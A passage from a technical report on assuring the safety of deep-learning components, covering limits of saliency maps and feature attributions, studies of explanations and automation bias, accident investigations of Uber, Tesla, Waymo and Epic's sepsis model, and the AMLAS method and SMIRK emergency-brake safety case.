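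An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may also examine only images without one. For hand X-rays without a tag, the gradient maps of faulty and normal networks differed, with a similarity of 0.37. But in practice there is no normal version of the network to compare with, and a single map doesn't show whether the network is faulty.

The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that measures whether a network uses a concept chosen by the engineer. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras, for example, the engineer collects images with and without stripes and finds the direction in the network's internal values that best separates them. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false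 alarms than the saliency maps. When they tested only for ordinary medical concepts, the results for faulty and normal networks were too similar to tell apart.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

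| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, explanations made people more cautious, lowering the network's median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 would not stop a release. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes its own measure for comparing methods, so the disagreement may partly concern how to score them.

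### A limit on what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that even correctly calculated attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

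Suppose a model's only feature is brightness, and its output is 60% confidence for the current image and 40% on average over the baseline images. Completeness then gives brightness the whole difference, an attribution of +20 points. Two models could both produce these values even if one becomes more confident as this image gets brighter and the other becomes less confident. Their averages can still match because the models also differ on images with very different brightness. The engineer sees +20 in both cases and can't tell whether more light will raise the model's confidence.

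The theorem extends this to many features. If a rule decides between two kinds of behaviour from the attribution alone, its worst-case success rates on models of each kind add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem requires the set of possible models to be flexible enough to include such pairs, as it generally is for neural networks. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear.

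Training might still tend to produce networks for which attributions are informative, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each, they trained ten networks and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, to see whether the output rose or fell and whether it was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the answers little better than chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result may be weaker evidence about heatmaps than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually look at whole regions.

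*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, even for very simple functions, attributions to individual features can fail when some features are correlated. Scoring groups of features together can avoid this. For an X-ray, that would mean scoring a whole tag rather than each of its pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method: changing the feature and running the network again. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the feature does. By their formula, five random changes would reveal such sensitivity at least 92% of the time. With ten features that may vary together, about 20,000 random changes are needed. Adebayo and colleagues had used the same method when they added tags to confirm which networks were faulty. This method is more reliable than a saliency map, but someone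 must first think to test the tag.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation helps an operator if it leads them to reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's decisions, but explanations added no benefit beyond the predictions. It also cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

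In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. When it was wrong, they answered correctly in 33.67% of cases, both after seeing its prediction and after also seeing an explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04% after they saw the explanation. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) most needed explanations when the AI was wrong, but they reported using them in only 48.1% of those cases, compared with 55.5% when it was right.

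The style of an explanation can also do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw the AI's predictions without explanations were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same with neutral written explanations, but lower with explanations designed to persuade.

Doctors tend to like saliency maps, but this is poor evidence that the maps help them. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons correctly diagnosed 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. Of the decisions they changed because of the map, 31% changed for the worse.

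In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they had Grad-CAM heatmaps. But they always read the images without heatmaps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing each image twice.

Any explanation has to overcome people's strong tendency to follow the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks on brain scans also misled inexperienced readers, who rated 63.3% of the scans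 as unremarkable without the marks and 23.3% with them. The marks made no difference to very experienced readers. Neither experiment tested explanations, but a heatmap that highlights the wrong spot might well mislead readers in the same way as a false mark.

Explanations seem to help when they contain information the person lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably improved people's accuracy at detecting deceptive texts, which is hard for people. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what readers could see for themselves. Recognising a pedestrian in a clear image is probably more like judging whether a text is positive or negative.

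People may make better decisions if they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. This procedure was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 experimental conditions that included explanations. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while the independent procedure raised it by 3 percentage points. Like a second sensor, a person who judges independently is less likely to repeat the network's error. The procedure takes time, so it suits hospitals better than moving cars.

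### Interpretable models, proven reliability, or both

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that developers should not rely on black-box models for high-stakes decisions, even with explanations. She says a post-hoc explanation can't match a network on every input, because it would then be as complicated as the network. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. She proposes models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules, and argues that these need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful measurements.

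Interpretable models are as predictable as ordinary software on unfamiliar inputs. If a car brakes whenever its radar detects an object more than 20 centimetres high within 40 metres, an engineer knows without testing that it will brake for an electric scooter, and also for an empty cardboard box.

Nobody knows how to write such rules for pixels. Cima and colleagues exclude interpretable models from their analysis because they assume these models could not perform well enough in the applications they consider. Rudin's group has also designed networks that classify an image by comparing it with learned examples, called prototypes. Cima and colleagues judge that people still can't work through these models by hand, because they contain neural networks. On an unfamiliar input, the comparison may fail in the same way as a feature-based monitor, for example by matching a dog to a cat prototype.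 A doctor or engineer who saw the two images side by side would notice the mistake, but a car has nobody to check them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends black boxes by arguing that medicine already accepts them. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. He would rather have careful evidence that a system is accurate than an explanation of why. The experiments with saliency maps support his distrust of plausible explanations.

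A clinical trial supports claims only about patients like those in the trial. London accepts this and wants to limit each system to tasks it has been validated for. That is feasible for a scanner whose maker can sample the hospitals that will use it, but much harder for a car on open roads, where new kinds of objects keep appearing.

Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli give explanations a more limited role in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022). Their example is a system that advises doctors when to take patients off a mechanical ventilator. They use explanations as one kind of evidence in a safety argument and conclude that this evidence is valuable but not sufficient.

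This seems the most defensible of the three positions, provided that good and bad findings carry different weight. If an explanation suggests that the ventilator system relies on the patient's bed number, and a direct test confirms it, the developers have found a fault. If the explanations include only breathing rate and oxygen, as doctors would expect, that is modest evidence that the system uses its data properly for patients like the ones examined. It doesn't show what the system will advise for a patient with a rare lung disease, because an explanation of one output does not predict the next. Cima and colleagues propose starting with the hypothesis that the network uses its data in the wrong way, then collecting enough evidence to reject it. The planted shortcuts suggest that reassuring saliency maps would be far from enough.

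SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project, also combined explanation with other safeguards. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), its aims included deep-learning software that engineers can trace to safety requirements, methods for explaining whether a prediction can be trusted, and safety designs for components of different criticality. It had case studies in cars, spacecraft and trains, and planned a review by outside certification experts. Its members published AI-FSM, a procedure that adapts conventional safety management to learned components. These outputs mainly concern how to organise development and where to place safeguards. BSC's description includes no figures on whether the explanations reduced errors on unfamiliar inputs.

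### Concepts and circuits

Concept-based methods let engineers examine a network's use of concepts they can name, such as stripes or a hospital tag, so they are more useful than pixel maps for testing a specific suspicion. A concept bottleneck network first predicts concepts, such as "red" and "eight-sided", and then calculates the label from those alone. If it mislabels a faded sign, an engineer can see that it failed to predict "red". But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that when people saw such concept predictions, they agreed with the model more often without becoming more accurate. Also, if none of the listed concepts fits an unfamiliar object, the network can only represent it with concepts that don't fit.

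Mechanistic interpretability, a more ambitious approach, tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network that produce its outputs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes part of an image classifier that detects cars by combining a detector for windows in the upper part of its field of view with one for wheels in the lower part. An engineer who knew this might predict that the network would have trouble with an upside-down car, even if no test image contained one. A saliency map of an upright car would not reveal this possible weakness. The engineer could then collect images of upside-down cars to check the prediction.

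Such understanding could support a claim about untested inputs, but so far it covers only parts of networks. In the same classifier, the researchers found a neuron that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, so even a correct account of one circuit may leave out other ways the network uses the same neurons. For now, this work contributes to safety evidence mainly by giving testers hypotheses to check. To rule out a dangerous response, engineers would need to know that their account of the network is complete. If it explained 95% of the network's behaviour on ordinary images, the remaining 5% might still determine how the network responds to an overturned lorry.

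## Accidents and investigations of deployed systems

An accident investigation can establish how one network responded to one scene and what the software and people around it did next. In the best-documented cases, unfamiliar input was rarely the only cause, and some systems detected the danger but responded badly.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the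 last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
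| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. But whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. The woman had been crossing the road for more than four seconds when the software first predicted a collision.

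The correct label might not have been enough either. By default, the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a marked crossing. It could do so only from a person's measured movement, and only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. In a safety argument, this would be an assumption that people cross at marked crossings. Uber had good reason to know that the assumption was false, because its operators routinely met people crossing elsewhere and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it.

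Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had been fatal, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 trips are fatal.

A woman pushing a bicycle at night may have been out of distribution for Uber's classifier. To find out, someone would have to search the training data for similar scenes, and none of the NTSB's findings concerns that data. The software did at times label her "other", meaning an unknown object. It then ignored her unless she was directly in the car's way, whereas the National Academies want a car to stay well away from an unknown object that might move. A better novelty detector would have made little difference unless the software also responded better to unknown objects.

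### Braking, backup and supervision

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. During that second, the software could check that the hazard was real and the operator could take over, but the car did not sound an alert to prompt her. If braking within these limits could not prevent the collision after the wait, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

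Uber introduced the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This is the usual trade-off between residual hazard and lost availability, but Uber made it in the braking software instead of in a monitor's threshold.

The lost second probably mattered less than it seems. The recorded speeds imply that the car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had started braking at the beginning of that period, with Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. If it had immediately braked at the full permitted level, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph. The car had already lost much more time while the system kept changing its label for her.

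The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the NTSB also cites a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, in which a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

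The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving and looked up about one second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and failure to address automation complacency as contributing causes. Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a system less carefully because it usually works. Uber had removed the second crew member from its test cars a few months earlier and rarely reviewed the videos of its operators. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

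Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to account for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without delay. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that Uber fixed these faults, but weaker evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians, because the engineers already knew what the test would contain.

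### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must stay attentive and take over when necessary. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system" meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In this report's terms, the detection system is a runtime monitor with the driver as the fallback.

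The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating the monitor that detects impaired cameras in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage on 18 March 2026 and listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In several, it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

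Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA (2026) then moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It was still at that stage in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA has so far expressed concern about a possible defect but has not found one.

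NHTSA calls conditions such as glare and fog relatively common, but they might still be out-of-distribution if Tesla's training data contained few examples. Alternatively, glare or dust may have hidden the vehicle ahead so completely that the image contained no information about it. More training images can help with unfamiliar glare, but not with a vehicle that the camera did not record. In that case, the car needs another sensor, or a monitor that warns the driver early enough.

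In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for data that could help distinguish these explanations. It asked how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or airborne dust, how often the monitor had raised correct and false alarms, and where Tesla had set its thresholds. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then alert the driver, and about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

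Other questions were about the problems caused by false alarms. NHTSA asked why Tesla had changed one visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked whether updates meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility had changed the rate of missed detections.

The regulator also asked Tesla whether some of its public statements were accurate. In one, Tesla said that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". That mileage makes it likely that some Tesla has recorded a given rare scene, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to handle it. The conditions in these nine crashes were also not rare.

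The human fallback can still fail, as it did in Tempe. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports on 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. A visibility warning is of little use to a sleeping driver, especially if it has no chime.

### Waymo's taxis at stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, reasoning that Waymo's taxis had probably done the same thing before, since the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. This seems to have been right. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a taxi stopped briefly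 and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Waymo recalled the software in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus but moved off before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm. The cars had apparently detected the bus but moved off too early. This suggests a planning fault, although a car might also move off because it no longer detects the flashing lights. School buses are common and the rule about them is well known, so unfamiliar input is not an obvious explanation.

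By the time of the recall, Waymo had already installed new software on every affected car. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered this sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times.

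The later incidents show that the first update did not solve the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations. Suppose Waymo's taxis had committed two violations a week for 12 weeks before the update and one a week for 30 weeks after it. The rate would have halved, yet 30 of the 54 violations would have come after the update. The count may also have been affected by changes in the fleet's mileage near school buses, or by people reporting more violations once they knew of the problem.

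At least one later incident may have had a different cause. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregated news report, describes a taxi that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If the report is accurate, the immediate fault was in operations. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin from that month and has not yet determined their cause.

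### Detecting a problem without handling it

A large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a weakness in another human fallback. Waymo's taxis stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. HeadTopics reports that they delayed one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 taxis by hand.

In a blog post that month, Waymo explained that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some requests took too long to answer. The cars had detected that something was unusual, so the main fault was again in operations.

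The fallback had worked as long as requests came at different times. If 500 cars each need one minute of help per hour, about eight people can handle the average load. If a power cut makes all 500 ask at once, those eight people need about an hour to help them all. A test of how often a car correctly asks for help would not reveal this delay, because it covers one car at a time.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, of Waymo cars that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross but, on faster roads, might only slow down instead of stopping. The fault was in planning, since the cars had perceived the hazard correctly. Waymo issued a further recall in June 2026, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes to the danger of driving at speed through freeway construction zones.

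### A sepsis model at a new hospital

In medicine, by contrast, a hospital can compare a model's alerts with what happened to every patient. Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

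The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Many of the correct alerts were unnecessary because doctors had already begun treatment. Only 183 correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

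Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of measurements, so the opacity of deep learning does not explain its failure, though Epic did keep the model's details private. It is also unclear whether unfamiliar patients were the main problem. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they record data, but Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the same patient could have sepsis under one definition and not the other.

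Epic revised the model the following year. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) reports that the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Such orders can make a model look accurate without helping anyone, since a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. This should make the training data more similar to each hospital's patients, but the hospital then needs to validate its own version.

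### What incident records can establish

A single well-documented accident can refute a general claim. For example, one crash without a warning disproves a manufacturer's claim that its monitor always warns the driver in time. An accident can also reveal an assumption that nobody had written down, such as that people cross only at crossings or that cars request help one at a time. Engineers can then look for the same assumption in other systems, including ones that have never had an accident.

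One crash can't refute a claim that failures are rare. To test such a claim, investigators need the failure rate, so they must know the number of miles or situations in which a failure could have happened. This is probably why NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. Even those figures wouldn't give the failure rate in fog unless Tesla also knew how many of the miles were driven in fog.

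The number of known failures may be wrong too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA thinks some may be missing from the count. Sometimes it is also unclear whether the software was driving. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in California in October 2026, Digital Trends reported that the driver had told investigators he was asleep with FSD on, but that they had not confirmed FSD was active. The Michigan study avoided these problems by starting with a full list of hospital stays, including those in which nothing had gone wrong.

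It is also easy to call an input out-of-distribution after an accident, because any scene is unique if described in enough detail. The training data probably contained no other woman pushing a red bicycle across that road at 9:58 on a Sunday evening, but they also contained no exact match for thousands of scenes that the car handled correctly. The diagnosis explains an accident only if the unusual feature made the network fail. Investigators could test this by showing the network similar scenes with and without the feature, and by counting how often the feature appeared in the training data. Both tests require the manufacturer's network and data, which outside researchers rarely have.

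## Complete safety arguments built for deep-learning components

Before any accident happens, a maker is supposed to set out its safety claims in a safety case, along with the assumptions behind them and the tests, proofs and monitors that support them. Stating the assumptions matters because accident investigators often find one that nobody had examined. Researchers have published methods for building safety cases for deep-learning components, and at least one complete example, for an emergency brake on a simulated road. The example's data are public, so readers can check the evidence, which in a few places does not support the claims.

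### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for building the safety case while developers build the component. It mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Each of the six stages produces a branch of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN):

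| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's engineers gave it, in the stated environment | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's role |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the network capture those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough for training and testing such a network | Data requirements, a log of how the data came about, checks on the data |
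| 4. Training | The developers chose and trained the network suitably | Development log, the developers' own tests |
| 5. Verification | The network meets each requirement on inputs absent from its development | Independent tests, formal proofs, or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system, and goes on doing so in use | Tests in realistic scenarios, a log of expected errors, monitoring |

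The first claim assumes that the engineers gave the component the right safety requirements. AMLAS leaves the evidence for this to the safety case of the whole car or aircraft.

In the second stage, developers turn a requirement about the world into one about the network's output. For example, a car 50 metres from a crossing might have to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. The network could then be required to detect people with 93% accuracy and to draw boxes around them that are at most 10% larger than necessary. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what such requirements specify.

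The third stage is to check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a classifier for 43 road signs, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a check might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Showing 99.9% accuracy in every combination by testing alone would take about 50 million independent images, and these would still not test the classifier on signs outside the 43 classes.

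In the fifth stage, testers look for realistic ways to make the network fail, using data that the developers have never seen. If developers knew which images the network failed on, they could train it to handle those images without fixing the general fault.

Unfamiliar inputs matter most in the sixth stage. Developers list the errors they expect in use, then argue that the system will notice them and respond safely. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest monitoring whether inputs stay close to the training data. But a list of expected errors is likely to omit errors caused by new kinds of objects.

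AMLAS helps developers identify which claims need evidence, but it doesn't define how much evidence is enough. The acceptable level of risk has to come from outside the method, such as from existing standards or the safety record of the system being replaced.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake for a simulated road

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, used AMLAS to build a complete safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

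The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

The hazard analysis found two dangers, either of which could be fatal. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something harmless, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, and the driver has no chance to counteract this.

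When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the system sends the latest camera image to a small version of the YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A few fixed rules then exclude impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in midair. The car brakes if the detection passes both checks.

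The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learns to reconstruct images like those it was trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. When the developers gave it whole camera images, it could detect large changes such as nightfall, but objects made too little difference to the error, so they gave it only the area around the detected object. They also switched it off for objects within 10 metres, where it couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people.

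The simulator had eight pedestrian models, and Borg and colleagues recorded each in 616 scenarios. They trained the detector on only three: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business clothes. The developers used two more for their own tests. Engineers from a company that had no part in training the network used the last three, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, for the final verification. Spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders represented OOD objects, and the training data included some of the cylinders.

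These are the main results of the verification:

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The first row understates the detector's success because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those that showed only shapes. The detector and monitor together found the pedestrian in about 98% of the images that contained one.

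The detector alone made too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor. With the monitor on, SMIRK rejected every shape. Most of the few remaining false detections were badly placed bounding boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been right.

Borg and colleagues took the 93% requirement from AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues had included it in a pedestrian-crossing example only as an illustration. Tests confirmed that SMIRK could meet the figure, but nobody derived it from an acceptable number of collisions.

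In the last stage, the complete SMIRK system drove through 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, and then through slightly altered versions of each. The 25 scenarios cover every pair of settings, such as a child with a fast car, but only about 1% of the 2,430 possible combinations of all the settings. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it braked for every pedestrian as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision.

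The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25 scenarios. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at almost full speed. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop from that speed, so the short distance doesn't fully explain the result. The radar or the brakes probably reacted late. The network met its requirement, but the component's safety case doesn't cover the rest of the system.

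### The construction worker

The monitor raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman.

Borg and colleagues don't give a separate miss rate for the construction worker within 50 metres, but their other figures imply that it was about 9%, which is above the limit of 7%. The average of 3.2% meets the requirement because the monitor hardly ever rejected the other two pedestrians. They checked one group separately, children, whom they considered the most troublesome, and found a miss rate of only 0.81%. They also require SMIRK to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

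The monitor arguably classified the construction worker correctly as unfamiliar, since nobody in the training data was dressed like him. The danger is that an alarm from the monitor cancels the braking, even when the detector has correctly found a pedestrian. SMIRK runs the monitor only after the detector reports a pedestrian, so the monitor can prevent ghost braking but cannot trigger braking for a pedestrian the detector missed. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter.

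The driving tests did not reveal this. Four of the 25 scenarios featured the construction worker, as did their four altered versions, and SMIRK braked in all eight. But if the monitor rejected him in 9% of encounters, SMIRK would still have a 47% chance of passing all eight tests.

Cancelling the braking makes some sense in SMIRK because an attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so the same design would need a different hazard analysis.

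Borg and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The simulated scenes vary little except for the clouds and contain only what developers have added, so the network has been exposed to very few objects other than pedestrians. All the shapes have the same simple radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The requirements cover only upright people, not someone lying in the road.

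### One branch about unfamiliar inputs

For a car on real roads, the safety case needs a branch about objects that its developers didn't foresee. In GSN, the top goal might be "In at most 6 of 100,000 encounters does the detector err on an OOD object without an alarm". The strategy beneath it divides the claim into three goals, each with its own evidence:

1. At most 1 encounter in 1,000 involves an OOD object. The evidence is a review of recordings from the road.
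2. The monitor accepts at most 20% of OOD objects. The evidence is a test on objects that the developers held back.
3. The network errs on at most 30% of the OOD objects that the monitor accepts. The evidence is a second analysis of the same test.

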